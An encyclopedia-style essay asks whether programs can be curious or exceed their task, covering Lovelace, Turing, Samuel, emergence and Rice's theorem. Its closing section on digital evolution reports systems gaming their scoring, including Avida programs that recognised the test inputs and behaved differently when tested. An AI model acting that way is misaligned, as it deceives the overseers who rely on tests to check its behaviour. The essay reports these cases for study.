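# Can a computer program become curious or act beyond its task? How such behaviour differs from scripted branching

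## What a program is, and what it means to follow one

Whether a computer program can become curious, or do something other than its assigned task, is a question in the philosophy of artificial intelligence (AI) and a practical one in robotics and machine learning. A common answer is that it can't, because a machine does what its program lays down, and anything that looks like curiosity is one more rule that a programmer put there. People who disagree point to systems whose behaviour surprised their builders. Both sides rely on the word "program", which covers things as different as the two rules of a thermostat and a neural network with billions of numbers that nobody chose by hand.

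### Instructions, branches and stored state

A program is a list of instructions that a machine carries out one after another. Turing's account in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) still holds. He started from a human clerk who calculates on paper with a book of rules and has no authority to depart from them. In the machine, a store (now called memory) replaces both the paper and the rule book. An executive unit does the individual operations, such as adding two numbers, and a control unit ensures that the instructions run in the right order. The instructions are stored as numbers. In Turing's example, the digits 6809430217 stand for "add the number in position 6809 to the number in position 4302 and put the result in position 4302", with the final 17 as the code for that operation.

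A machine follows a program only in the sense that its circuits pass from one instruction to the next. Unlike a clerk, who reads a rule, understands it and could disobey it, the machine's control is built so that the next instruction always runs.

Usually the control takes the instructions in order of position. At a branch, the next step depends on a condition. In Turing's example, the machine checks whether position 4505 contains a zero. If it does, the machine jumps to the instruction in position 6707; otherwise it continues in order. Branches also allow the machine to repeat a few instructions until some condition holds. Turing compared this to a mother who wants her son to ask at the cobbler's each morning whether her shoes are ready. Instead of asking him afresh every day, she can pin up one notice in the hall that tells him to ask each morning and to tear the notice down when he brings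 the shoes home.

The same instructions can produce different behaviour on different occasions because a program also has input and stored state. Input is whatever reaches it from outside, such as a key press or a camera image. Stored state is whatever it has kept in memory from earlier steps. Turing illustrates this with a wheel that clicks through a third of a turn every second unless a lever holds it still. Anyone who knows the wheel's position (its state) and the lever's position (its input) can work out where the wheel will be next. A computer works the same way, with vastly more states. Turing put the number for the machine then running at Manchester at about 2^165,000.

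Programs can also use random numbers. Turing imagined an instruction to throw a die and store the result, and he remarked that an observer cannot normally tell such a machine from one that bases its choices on the fixed digits of π. Most software today is closer to the π machine, because it calculates a random-looking sequence from a starting number, called the seed, and the same seed produces the same sequence. Random numbers make a program's behaviour vary, but they do not direct it towards a goal.

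### Three ways behaviour gets into a machine

The oldest way to set a program's behaviour is to write its rules by hand. Russell and Norvig give a small example in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their AI textbook, where "agent" means anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them. Their agent is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. It senses which square it is on and whether that square is dirty, and its program has three rules: on a dirty square, suck; on a clean left square, move right; on a clean right square, move left. A programmer could instead write a table with an action for every possible history of observations. There are four possible observations at each step, so there are 4^10 ten-step histories alone, a little over a million. The three rules cover all of them because they depend only on the present observation. For chess, such a table would need at least 10^150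 entries.

Hand-written rules reflect their author's assumptions. Without its location sensor, the two-square cleaner has no good fixed response to a clean floor, because a rule that always moves it left fails forever if it starts on the left, and a rule that always moves it right has the same problem on the other side. Flipping a coin to choose the direction gets it across in two steps on average. Russell and Norvig also describe the sphex wasp, which drags a caterpillar to its burrow, goes in to check the burrow, then comes out and pulls the caterpillar inside. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, the wasp goes back to the dragging step, and by their account it does so even after dozens of such interventions. They say an agent lacks autonomy when it relies on its designer's prior knowledge rather than its own observations.

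To build a planner, a programmer supplies a goal, a model of what each action does to the world, and a search procedure that tries sequences of actions in the model until one reaches the goal. The programmer does not specify which actions to take. *Intelligent Agents* compares two automatic drivers behind a car with its brake lights on. The first brakes because it has a rule to brake when it sees brake lights. The second has a model that predicts the car in front will slow down, and it brakes because that is the only action in the model that avoids a collision. When it starts to rain, correcting one fact about the brakes changes every way the second driver uses them, whereas a programmer would have to rewrite the first driver's rules.

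Training adjusts a policy, the rule by which a system picks its next action from what it has observed. Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines a policy as a function that gives each available action a probability in each state. In the systems discussed here, a neural network computes those probabilities through a long series of multiplications and additions, using adjustable multipliers called weights. At first the weights are arbitrary, and so is the behaviour. The system acts and receives a reward score, and the training procedure shifts the weights slightly to make actions that led to more reward more probable. After many rounds, the weights produce behaviour that no one wrote. The programmer wrote the reward calculation and the procedure for shifting the weights, but not the responses or a plan. The quantity that training raises is the system's objective. It can differ from the task,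 which is what someone told the system to do, and from what the designers intended.

### Language models and agents

A language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, usually a word or part of one. The model produces whole passages when a program feeds each prediction back in as input. Further training, often with rewards, turns it into an assistant that answers requests. Whoever deploys the model usually places a system prompt before the conversation, which describes the model's role, its rules and the tools it may use in ordinary language. This prompt is input to the model, so it changes how probable different outputs are, but unlike code, it contains no branch that forces a particular response.

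A language-model agent runs such a model in a loop. A short conventional program passes the system prompt and the task to the model. If the output requests a tool, such as a web search or a command on a computer, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This repeats until the model produces a final answer or the program reaches a limit on the number of rounds. *Building effective agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, distinguishes agents from workflows. A workflow follows a path that a programmer has fixed in code, while in an agent the model's output determines the steps and the choice of tools. The loop around an agent can be nearly as simple as the vacuum cleaner's three rules, so it explains little of the agent's behaviour, which comes mostly from the model's weights and the text that has built up so far.

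### Three cleaning robots

Imagine three robots with the same body (wheels, a brush, a camera, a bumper and some memory). Their owner tells all three to keep the floor of the same flat clean.

Robot A follows if-then rules that a programmer wrote. If there is dirt underneath, it runs the brush. If the bumper touches something, it backs off and turns through a random angle. If the battery is low, it goes to the charger. Otherwise, it drives on.

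Robot B has a map of the flat and a model of what its movements do, instead of such a list. It searches for a sequence of actions that will clean the floor.

Robot C runs a learned policy and keeps training while it works. Part of its reward is for clean floor, and the rest is an intrinsic reward, meaning one that a system computes from its own learning or surprise rather than from success at a task. C's intrinsic reward depends on how much better the robot gets at predicting what its camera and bumper will register next. Later sections give the formulas for these rewards and the tests that tell the three robots apart.

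### Why branches cannot be the difference

It is tempting to say that A merely branches while C does something of another order. At the level of machine code this is wrong. B's search consists largely of branches: has the search already covered this position, is this route shorter than the last, is the floor clean at the end of it? C's network looks more like plain arithmetic, but there are conditions in it too. In many networks each unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes the sum on if it is positive, and passes on zero if it is not. That is an if-then rule. (A chip may carry it out by selecting one of two values, without a jump to another instruction, but the condition still settles the result.)

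Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees*, proved that every network that consists of such units and picks one action from a fixed list has an exactly equivalent decision tree. The tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions with an action at the end of each path. Their procedure divides the possible inputs wherever a unit switches between zero and a positive value, and again wherever a different action gets the highest score. It stops on each path when only one action remains.

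Their worked example has two inputs, x₀ and x₁, one hidden unit and three actions. The hidden unit computes max(0, x₁), and the actions receive the scores 0.001, 0 and max(0, x₁). Whatever the value of x₀, the network picks action 3 if x₁ is greater than 0.001 and action 1 if it is not. In one of the two control problems the team used to test the method, the inputs are the position and velocity of an underpowered car in a valley, and the actions are push left, idle and push right. With those labels, the network pushes the car right if it is already rolling right and pushes it left otherwise.

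Chang and colleagues converted every controller they tried in under a minute, but those controllers had only two or four inputs. Their upper bound on the size of the tree grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so writing out the tree for a robot with thousands of camera pixels looks hopeless in practice. Aytekin (2022), in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, trained a network of five units to reproduce the curve y = x². Its full tree had 16 end points, and 5 remained after redundant questions and impossible paths were removed. A first layer of 64 units, still tiny by current standards, gives at least 2^64 branches before any such pruning. Conversely, Jaakkola and Lee state in *Locally Constant Networks* that M units are enough to represent a tree with 2^M end points. This is a good reason to train a network rather than write the tree by hand, but the trained network still has the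 branches.

Many networks, including language models, use smooth functions instead of the units described above, which switch between zero and a positive value. For smooth functions, Aytekin's tree becomes infinitely wide, which leaves a gap in the argument. But that result concerns exact real numbers, while an actual computer stores each number with a limited number of digits and has finitely many states. Turing's description of the wheel therefore still applies to it, and a finite but enormous table gives the next state for every combination of state and input.

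Conversion also works in the opposite direction. *Editable XAI* (2026) presents a method that converts a user-written decision tree exactly into a neural network, without training. Robot A's rules could therefore be put in a network without changing the robot's behaviour. Finding branches or weights inside a robot is thus not enough to tell which sort of robot it is.

The difference must lie in what the choices depend on. An agent's choice can depend only on what it has observed so far, what its builders put in, and perhaps a random number. Suppose the owner of the three robots hangs a wind chime in a corner that is already clean. The chime affects A's choices only if it triggers one of the written rules, for instance by touching the bumper. It affects B's choices if, according to B's model, it affects how to get the floor clean. C's choices depend on those effects too, but if the training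 works as intended, they also depend on something about C itself, namely how much it still has to learn about the way the chime moves. We can test for such dependence by changing one thing at a time, without settling whether the underlying code branches.

### Three questions in one

The title question combines three questions that can have different answers. The first is whether a system's behaviour can be new, meaning that nobody wrote it down or foresaw it. The second is whether the system can be curious, which here means that it seeks information about what it does not yet know, for its own sake, leaving aside whether curiosity must also be felt. The third is whether the system can leave its task and do something its instructions do not call for.

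Robot A can do something new without being curious, because its random turns may well trace a path across the floor that no one has ever seen. It can also leave its task without doing anything new or curious. If its programmer had added a rule to stop cleaning at noon and play an advertisement, A would depart from its owner's instructions while following its program exactly. C might be curious about how dust gathers under the radiator and keep cleaning while it finds out. B is harder to classify. It may push open a cupboard door and inspect the inside, which looks like curiosity from across the room, even though its search has only identified the cupboard as a place where dirt might be.

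## The claim that machines only do what they are programmed to do

Someone watching Robot B inspect the cupboard may object that it, like A and C, is only doing what a programmer made it do. This objection is older than electronic computers. Ada Lovelace made the best-known version in 1843, writing about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished.

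### Lovelace's remark in its context

Babbage lectured on the engine in Turin in 1840, and Luigi Menabrea, then a military engineer, published an account of the lectures in French in 1842. Lovelace translated it into English and added long notes, lettered A to G, which she wrote in close collaboration with Babbage.

Near the start of Note G in her *Notes* to *A Sketch of the Analytical Engine invented by Charles Babbage*, Lovelace warned readers against exaggerated ideas about the engine. She wrote that people tend to overrate a new invention, then undervalue it when they discover their mistake. The engine, in her words, "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform". She said it could follow a mathematical analysis but could not anticipate new relations or truths.

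Ordering the engine to do something meant listing the operations. The rest of Note G does this for the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions used in formulas for sums of powers. Lovelace broke the calculation into single additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions. The engine could also branch, changing its procedure when a specified condition occurred.

Lovelace thought a person could give the engine instructions without knowing what results it would produce. In Note F, she pointed out that nobody needs to have worked a formula through beforehand, as long as they know the series of operations. Her example was the set of numbers that describe disturbances in the Moon's orbit. Astronomers had published rival values for about 295 of them, of which only 101 agreed exactly and 14 differed in sign. She expected the engine to remove errors of calculation and so produce results that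 people had failed to settle by hand.

Her claim is therefore that the method must come from a person, who has to know how to get the answer but not what the answer is. She was also writing about one particular machine, and she described no way for it to improve its own methods.

### Turing's replies

Turing restated the objection in 1950 as the claim that a machine can never take us by surprise, and he answered that machines surprised him all the time. He said this was because he did not calculate carefully enough what to expect, or calculated in a hurry and got it wrong. Such surprise shows little on its own, since even a predictable event can surprise someone who has miscalculated. Turing expected critics to say that the surprise was a creative act of his own mind and no credit to the machine. He replied that finding a book or another person surprising takes just as much of a creative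 act.

Turing's better argument was that people who grasp a fact do not at once grasp everything that follows from it, though he thought philosophers and mathematicians easily assume they do. If they did, a programmer who understood a program would already know all its results, and running it would add nothing. In a 1951 radio talk he set a slightly stricter standard. If a program led to something interesting that its makers had not anticipated, he was inclined to say that the machine had originated it.

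Turing's paper also proposes a way to build machines that learn. *Turing's Responses to Two Objections* (Abramson, 2008) argues that we understand Turing's answer to Lovelace better if we read this proposal as part of it. Turing suggested writing a program for a child's mind, which he hoped would be fairly simple, and then educating it. A teacher would reward and punish the machine, which would tend to repeat whatever came before a reward and avoid whatever came before a punishment. The teacher would often have little idea of what was going on inside the machine. Turing thought this made it strange to insist that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do.

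Turing asked how learning can change a machine's rules if those rules completely describe how it will react whatever happens to it. He answered that the rules that change are more modest than the fixed ones and hold only temporarily. In Robot C, for example, learning changes the weights using a procedure that stays the same.

Little of this had been achieved by 1950. Turing said he had taught one such child machine a few things, but by methods too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

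### Wiener, Samuel and the checkers program

By the end of the decade, Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had written a working program that learned to play checkers (draughts). It scored a position by measuring features of the board, multiplying each by a weight and adding up the results. It looked a few moves ahead, compared the score there with the current position's score, and adjusted the weights to bring the two closer.

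Samuel supplied the rules, a "sense of direction" (a fixed preference for being ahead in pieces) and a list of features he thought were relevant to the game. He did not supply the weights, whose sizes and signs he described as unknown, so for some features he had not settled whether more was good or bad. After 8 or 10 hours of play, the program could beat him.

Beating Samuel was not a very high standard. The program later became famous for a win over Robert Nealey, a strong player. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* describes a replay of that game with a much stronger program from the 1990s, which showed that one move, praised in earlier commentary as a masterstroke, was a blunder that would have let Nealey draw. But to count against Lovelace's claim, the program only had to play better than the person who wrote it.

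Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), rejected outright the view that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody put into it. His argument appeared in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), the version published in *Science* of a lecture he gave at the end of 1959. He granted that the checkers program had a rigid list of factors to consider, but said that within that list it showed originality in its tactics, which could be quite unforeseen, and in how it weighted its strategy.

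Norbert Wiener worried about control. He allowed that people can perhaps always understand a machine eventually, but they may do so long after it has acted. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner is bankrupted by unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

Samuel replied in *Science* that September that a machine "is not a genie" (Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the passage with cuts). He wrote that it has no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". In his view, any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by rules the programmer specified. He accepted that a program might one day rewrite its own rules, or even the way it rewrites them, but only after someone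 had instructed it how. He said that anyone who disagreed had to believe either in magic or that human action is as mechanical as the machine's.

Neither Wiener nor Samuel disputed what the checkers program did. Wiener argued that its programmer had not foreseen its play, and Samuel that the programmer had supplied its purpose and method. Both claims are true. But given his own description of the weights, Samuel could not claim to have put in the specific judgements the program used to beat him. His slogan makes sense only if putting in a procedure counts as putting in whatever the procedure produces.

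Samuel (1981) had not changed his mind. Commenting on a 1952 paper by Wiener, he quoted Wiener's statement from that time that the dangers of machines come from human stupidity, not from any independent will in the machines. Computers had become far more complex since then, he wrote, but the conclusion was still valid.

### Four meanings of "programmed to"

The argument that Lovelace's remark has come to stand for has two premises and a conclusion:

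1. Everything a machine does follows from its program and its input.
2. Whatever follows from the program was put there by the programmer.
3. So the machine originates nothing.

The claim sounds compelling because "the machine was programmed to do it" can mean at least four things. The program may determine the act, so that nothing else could have happened with the same program and input. The program may explicitly specify the act, as Robot A's program tells it to back away from obstacles. The programmer may have intended the act, or may have foreseen it. An act can easily be programmed in one of these senses but not another. If Robot A gets stuck under the sofa every Tuesday, after the owner has moved the coffee table, its program and surroundings determine that outcome. Nobody wrote it into the program or wanted it, although everyone foresees it after three weeks.

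| Meaning of "programmed to" | Does every act follow from program and input in this sense? | Did the programmer put every act there in this sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Determined by | Yes, if the program includes stored state and weights, any random numbers count as input, and the hardware works | Not in general: input and training data also determine the act |
| Written out in | No: even A's path across the floor is not in its rules | No, wherever a program searches or learns |
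| Intended by | No: programs contain mistakes | Often in outline, seldom in detail |
| Foreseen by | No | No |

Premise 1 is true only if "follows from" means "determined by". Premise 2 is plausible mainly under the other meanings, because we picture a programmer who writes an instruction, wants it carried out and knows what it will do. The argument is invalid if the phrase has a different meaning in each premise.

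It is difficult for a defender of the claim to keep to the first sense throughout, because the programmer determines only some of the causes of what a machine does. Suppose two copies of Robot C run the same code, one in a flat with a wind chime and the other in a flat with a cat. After a month their weights differ, and so does their behaviour, though the programmer chose neither the cat nor the chime. A defender can reply that the programmer still chose the procedure for learning from them. The Spectator (1951) had already made this point about early computers, which could modify their own programs "in ways laid down by the programmer". The reply is correct, but it doesn't settle what the procedure will lead to in any particular flat.

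The premise is more plausible for a program with no outside input. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin used a computer to search for whole numbers that would refute a conjecture of Euler's, and it found that 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵. Their program and the laws of arithmetic determined that result before the machine started. But to say that they therefore put the result there is to make the assumption Turing criticised, that anyone who knows the premises also knows their consequences.

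The argument also depends on the premise that nothing originates what earlier causes have determined. Random numbers don't help a machine here, since choosing an act at random doesn't make it any more the machine's own work. The premise also applies to people, if what they do follows from their genes, upbringing and circumstances. Samuel saw this, which is why his reply ends with the human will. His conclusion depends on people being exempt from the kind of causation that governs machines. That may be so, but inspecting checkers programs cannot support such a large claim about people.

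### Originality as more than surprise

The best defences of Lovelace drop the argument from programming, or at least don't lean on it, and ask more of the word "originate".

Sylvie Delacroix, who writes on law and ethics, argued in 2021 that Turing changed the subject when he replaced origination with surprise. Lovelace never mentions surprise, and the two often occur separately. A rainbow can surprise us although it isn't trying to do anything, and we may know a friend well enough that their original theorem doesn't surprise us. Delacroix also separates trivial surprises, which come from our limited ability to store and process data, from ones that make us revise our understanding of something. The surprises Turing got from his slipshod calculations were trivial.

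Delacroix's hardest case is AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. In 2016 it made a move, known as "Move 37", that no expert had considered worth playing. The move changed how experts understood the game, but Delacroix still denies that AlphaGo originated anything. The move was one of a vast number that the rules allow, and it was the experts who saw that it called their shared assumptions into question. On her account, originating something takes an effort to interpret what other people expect, and to challenge those expectations while remaining intelligible to them. This requires more than novelty or what she calls operational autonomy, the kind a pupil has after mastering long division.

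Delacroix's standard seems right for one important kind of originality, the kind we look for in art or moral reform. It may be too strict for mathematics or Go, where a proof or a move can be good whether or not its author had anybody's expectations in mind. Her argument also no longer supports the claim that running a program prevents a machine from originating things, because she attributes machines' shortcomings to a lack of interpretive abilities. She says that today's systems are still far from having those abilities, and we can find out whether that will stay true by studying the systems. Her standard also has no direct bearing on curiosity, since an infant who repeatedly drops a spoon to see what happens is curious without challenging the norms of a culture.

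Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci took a different line in 2001. They objected that Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, rewards tricks, and they proposed a "Lovelace Test" to replace it. An artificial agent passes if three conditions hold:

- It produces some output.
- The output is not a fluke of the hardware, and comes from processes that the agent can repeat.
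- The designer, or someone with the designer's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how the agent produced it from its architecture, its stored knowledge and its basic functions.

The test rules out the kind of surprise that Turing put down to his own hasty calculations, because the designer must be unable to explain the output even after examining it properly. Brutus, a program Bringsjord worked on with Ferrucci, writes short stories about betrayal. It fails the test because its designers know how they made the stories come out as they do.

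The third condition is a problem because it makes originality depend on what the designer can explain. Suppose a designer cannot explain an output on Monday but can on Friday, with better tools for reading the network. The agent would no longer count as original, even though it had not changed. The result also depends on how much detail an explanation needs. If a complete record of every operation is enough, no ordinary program can pass, because someone with enough time could always print that record. If the explanation must show in terms a person can follow why that particular output appeared, many large neural networks might pass only because they are hard to interpret. We would still credit Mozart with a symphony even if a neuroscientist could fully explain how his brain produced it.

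The electrical engineer Robert Marks, a prominent present-day defender of Lovelace, argues that any creativity in a program's output was put there by its programmer. The strongest support for this view is that much of what a program does comes from its programmer. Samuel, for example, chose the features that his checkers program used. The program could reweight these features and choose among them, but it had no effective way to invent new ones, as a person can by looking at the board and thinking of something new to measure. Samuel later counted this inability among the program's most glaring defects.

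The defect limited what the program could find, but it did not make Samuel the author of what the program did find. He wanted it to win, but he did not have in mind the weights or moves by which it would win. If he had known them, he could have played the moves himself. Similarly, when a violin pupil comes to play better than the teacher, we give the teacher credit, sometimes most of it, without supposing that the pupil's performance was already in the lessons.

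### Whose drive is it?

Even if a machine can produce something new, its reasons for acting may still belong to someone else. Robot C seeks out whatever it is still learning to predict because its programmer wrote a reward that makes it do so. One could therefore argue that the curiosity is indirectly the programmer's.

Robin Hill, who teaches computer science at the University of Wyoming, argues in Communications of the ACM that AlphaGo does not want to win and a neural network does not want to learn what a zebra looks like. In her view, their apparent wants are signs of a human will that came first. She then looks for a place where a computer could keep a want of its own, using the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. It has a tape of symbols, a set of internal states and a table of rules for moving between them. If the want is in the states, the rules or the data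 on the tape, we still have to ask what put it there. A randomly flipped bit would not count as a want, because willing is deliberate. She also rejects the idea that the want might emerge from the whole, because she thinks observers project such properties from outside. A running process could perhaps be a want, but a Turing machine is only a definition, not a running process.

In the last step, Hill concedes more than she seems to. Nobody thinks that a definition wants anything, but the robots in the flat are running processes, and if a running process could want something, Hill has not ruled out that they do. Her demand for an origin is a more serious objection, but it applies to humans too. If every goal needs an earlier act of will to produce it, then human goals do as well, and the series either never ends or begins with something that nobody willed.

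Nobody decides to feel hunger or to be a baby who reaches for anything that rattles. Genes supply some of these drives, and parents and schools strengthen or discourage them. Turing made a related point about originality when he asked who could be certain that their original work had not grown from a seed planted by teaching. We still call a child's curiosity the child's own, so a drive that came from outside does not, for that reason alone, belong to somebody else.

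One of several replies to this comparison is that a programmer has a plan, whereas evolution had none, and that a drive one agent installs in another for its own purposes still belongs to the installer. The philosopher Alfred Mele illustrates this worry with a thought experiment. A goddess who can predict everything assembles a human embryo, atom by atom, so that the man it grows into will perform one particular act thirty years later. Many people feel that the act is not fully his, even though he deliberates and chooses like anyone else.

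The goddess, however, planned the act itself. A programmer who adds a rule making Robot A play an advertisement at noon is in the same position. C's programmer is more like parents who select an embryo likely to grow into an inquisitive child. They intend her to be curious, but they don't know whether she will take up beetles or coins. If she takes up beetles, it would be odd to say that the interest belongs to her parents. The reply from design is therefore strongest where the designer settled the details, and it weakens as the details come to depend on what the system encounters.

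Another reply is that people can turn against their drives. Harry Frankfurt's example is an addict who craves a drug and wishes that he did not. The addict does not identify with his craving, and Frankfurt took this ability to want or not want one's own desires to be central to being a person. Robot C acts on its reward but has no attitude towards it. If a drive is one's own only after one has examined and endorsed it, then C's drive is not its own. By that standard, though, a one-year-old's curiosity isn't her own either, and neither is a rat's. The ability to endorse or reject a drive matters for responsibility, but it isn't needed to have one.

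One could also adopt Samuel's position that the human will is not mechanical, or argue that people *feel* their drives and machines don't. Those would be real differences, but neither concerns who supplied the drive, so neither supports the original objection.

The reply that seems hardest to dismiss is that a machine's owner keeps control over what it pursues. C's owner could delete the curiosity term tonight, and by tomorrow C might pass the wind chime without slowing down. Parents can't remove a child's curiosity this way. Wiener thought that people want both complete intelligence and complete subservience from their machines, as slaveholders did from their slaves, and that the two are incompatible. But human motives can also be changed from outside. Some drugs for Parkinson's disease bring on compulsive gambling in people who never cared for it, and the urge often fades when a doctor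 lowers the dose. A patient's family will tend to say that the gambling wasn't really him, but they rarely attribute it to the doctor. They also don't conclude that his lifelong love of birdwatching belonged to someone else just because a drug could have taken that away too.

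## New behaviour from fixed rules

A programmer may not know what a program will do, even if it has only two rules, no learning, no random numbers and no input after the start. The best-known example is Langton's ant, which the computer scientist Christopher Langton introduced in 1986 in his work on artificial life.

### Langton's ant

The ant stands on one square of an endless grid and faces north, south, east or west. Every square is either white or black. Etse (2026), in *How Long Can the Escaping Ant Be Confined?*, gives the rules as follows (some authors swap left and right, which only mirrors the picture):

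- On a white square, the ant turns right, changes the square to black and moves forward one square.
- On a black square, the ant turns left, changes the square to white and moves forward one square.

The ant starts facing north on a grid of white squares. It turns east, blackens its square and moves on. The next three squares are also white, so it keeps turning right, and after four steps it is back where it started, having blackened a two-by-two block. Its starting square is now black, so on the fifth step it turns left, whitens the square and moves west. Three more right turns bring it back to the start at step eight. The six black squares now form a pattern that looks the same after a half turn. On the ninth step the ant moves west onto a square it blackened earlier, and from then on it keeps returning to squares it has already changed.

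Symmetrical patterns keep appearing for about 500 steps. Then the ant's path looks erratic until around step 10,000, when it suddenly settles into a cycle of 104 steps that repeats forever. Each cycle moves the ant two squares along a diagonal, leaving a band of squares known as the highway. Neither the diagonal nor the number 104 appears in the rules. According to *Explaining Emergence* (2023), a mathematician who had never seen the ant run could not say where it ends up without simulating it step by step.

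We can prove some things about the ant without running it. Leonid Bunimovich and Serge Troubetzkoy proved that it never stays inside a finite area. Because the ant makes a quarter turn at every step, its moves alternate between horizontal and vertical, so it enters any given square either always horizontally or always vertically. The rules also work backwards, so an ant trapped in a finite area would have to repeat the same loop forever. Suppose the ant enters horizontally at a corner of that loop whose only neighbours in the loop are to the right and below. It must come from the right and leave either up or down. Each visit changes the square's colour, so the ant alternates between leaving up and leaving down. Going up takes it out of the loop, which contradicts the assumption that it was trapped.

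Nobody has proved that the ant always ends up on the highway. Gajardo, Lutfalla and Rao (2024), in *Ants on the highway*, ran it at least 100 million times from random patterns of 11 by 11 squares, and it reached the highway every time. They also tested related ants that use more colours. One of these reached a highway in about 23% of runs, and it was the same highway in all but about three in a million of those runs. Gajardo and colleagues therefore think the original ant may also have another ending, so rare that it has not appeared in any simulation.

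### Weak emergence

The philosopher Mark Bedau calls patterns like the highway weakly emergent. *Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) defines the term for a system made of small parts that change according to a rule. A large-scale state of the system is weakly emergent if one can derive it from that rule and the external conditions, but only by simulation. The ant's only external condition is its starting pattern, while a robot's include everything its sensors pick up later. Simulation means applying the rule one step at a time, so looking twice as far ahead takes roughly twice the work.

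Bedau's main example is John Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid are either alive or dead. A living cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. The R pentomino, a pattern of five living cells, throws off debris in all directions. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find out whether it grows forever is to run it. It stops growing after 1,103 steps.

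Bedau, in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, compares the R pentomino with a rule under which a dead cell comes alive if any neighbour is alive, and living cells never die. A single living cell then becomes a square that grows by one cell per step in every direction, so we can immediately tell how big it will be after a million steps. The rules fully determine what happens in both cases, but only the R pentomino's fate is weakly emergent.

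Some philosophers object that weak emergence describes the observer's limits rather than the system itself. Berenstain, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, attributes versions of this objection to Jessica Wilson and Kari Theurer. Bedau replies that his definition concerns which derivations exist, whether or not anyone has found them. Even a being that could calculate far faster than we can would have to go through the steps. If someone discovered a shortcut, it would show that the pattern had never been weakly emergent.

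This reply makes weak emergence objective but hard to confirm. Bedau admits that he knows of no proof that the R pentomino lacks a shortcut, and says that such claims rest on empirical evidence. He later allowed for degrees of emergence, including patterns that have a shortcut in principle but that people must simulate in practice. This weaker kind is enough to show that a programmer did not foresee a result, because the programmer could not have used a shortcut that nobody has found.

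Wilson also objects that a pattern can be weakly emergent and still be nothing more than its parts. Bedau accepts this, and it seems right, because the highway consists entirely of the ant's individual steps. Weak emergence therefore counts against the idea that a programmer foresees whatever the rules produce, but it gives no reason to think that the machine does anything other than follow its rules. It also differs from the surprises that Turing blamed on his own hasty calculations, because even a careful calculation of the ant's path would have to go through the 10,000 steps.

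### Counting paths

A program with more branches is harder to predict for the simpler reason that it has more possible paths. Suppose Robot A turned either left or right after each collision, instead of through a random angle. After 50 collisions there would be 2^50 possible sequences of turns, or about 10^15, and every ten further collisions would multiply that number by about a thousand. Checking the sequences for 50 collisions at a million per second would take nearly 36 years, so even a programmer who wrote every branch cannot have checked every path.

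But such numbers can make the problem look harder than it is, because we can often reason about all the paths at once. If a program adds either 0 or 1 to a total at each of 50 branches, it has about 10^15 paths but only 51 possible totals. Robot A's programmer can be sure, without tracing each route, that the robot will back off from every obstacle its bumper detects (if the hardware works).

Etse proves that while the ant stays inside a finite connected area, the same colouring of that area cannot occur twice. An area of *d* squares has 2^*d* colourings, so the ant must leave within 2^*d* steps. For a nine-by-nine area, that limit is about 2.4 × 10^24. Etse lowers this limit to 10!, or 3,628,800, by treating the border and the interior separately.

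### Rice's theorem

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no checker can decide correctly, for every program, whether that program will ever do some particular thing. Rice's theorem applies to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack.

The proof builds on Turing's 1936 result that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose we had a checker that could decide whether any given program ever prints the word "dust". We could take any program P and write a new one that runs P with its output switched off and then prints "dust". The new program prints the word exactly when P stops, so we could use the checker to decide whether any program stops. Since no program can do that, the checker cannot exist.

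The same limit applies to some very simple systems. In *Complexity of Langton's Ant*, Gajardo, Moreira and Goles built logic gates out of coloured squares, so that the ant's path through them carries out a calculation. With a suitable infinite starting pattern, the ant can compute anything a computer can, so some questions about its future are undecidable. It is not known whether this is also true for finite patterns. If the ant always reaches the highway from a finite pattern, it isn't true, because one could run the ant until the highway appears and then predict the rest of its path.

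Rice's theorem is about all programs and assumes unlimited memory. It does not rule out proving that one particular program is safe, and programmers routinely use checkers that sometimes return an inconclusive result. A real robot's memory is finite, so without input or random numbers its control program would eventually return to an earlier state and repeat itself. With input, a checker could in principle try every possible input in every state the program can reach. Brute force is rarely feasible, though, because a single kilobyte of memory has about 10^2466 states.

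### Surprises in digital evolution

Unlike the ant's highway, which achieves nothing in particular, digital evolution produces unforeseen behaviour that is good at something. A program makes many copies of a design with random changes, scores them and repeats the process with the best ones. The researcher writes the scoring rule, then sees which designs do well.

In the early 1990s Karl Sims used this method to evolve simulated creatures made of blocks, hoping they would learn to walk. He scored them by their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. They evolved tall, rigid bodies instead of useful legs, and kept their speed high throughout the test by falling over, some with a somersault. To prevent this, Sims had to let each creature settle before he started measuring.

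Avida is a system in which small programs copy themselves and compete for computing time. Charles Ofria wanted to prevent them from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he tested each mutant separately and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. The copying rate held steady for a while and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test always supplied the same inputs, and that programs had evolved which stopped copying themselves when they received those inputs. When he varied the inputs, programs evolved that did the tasks that raised their speed only some of the time, so some of them passed the test.

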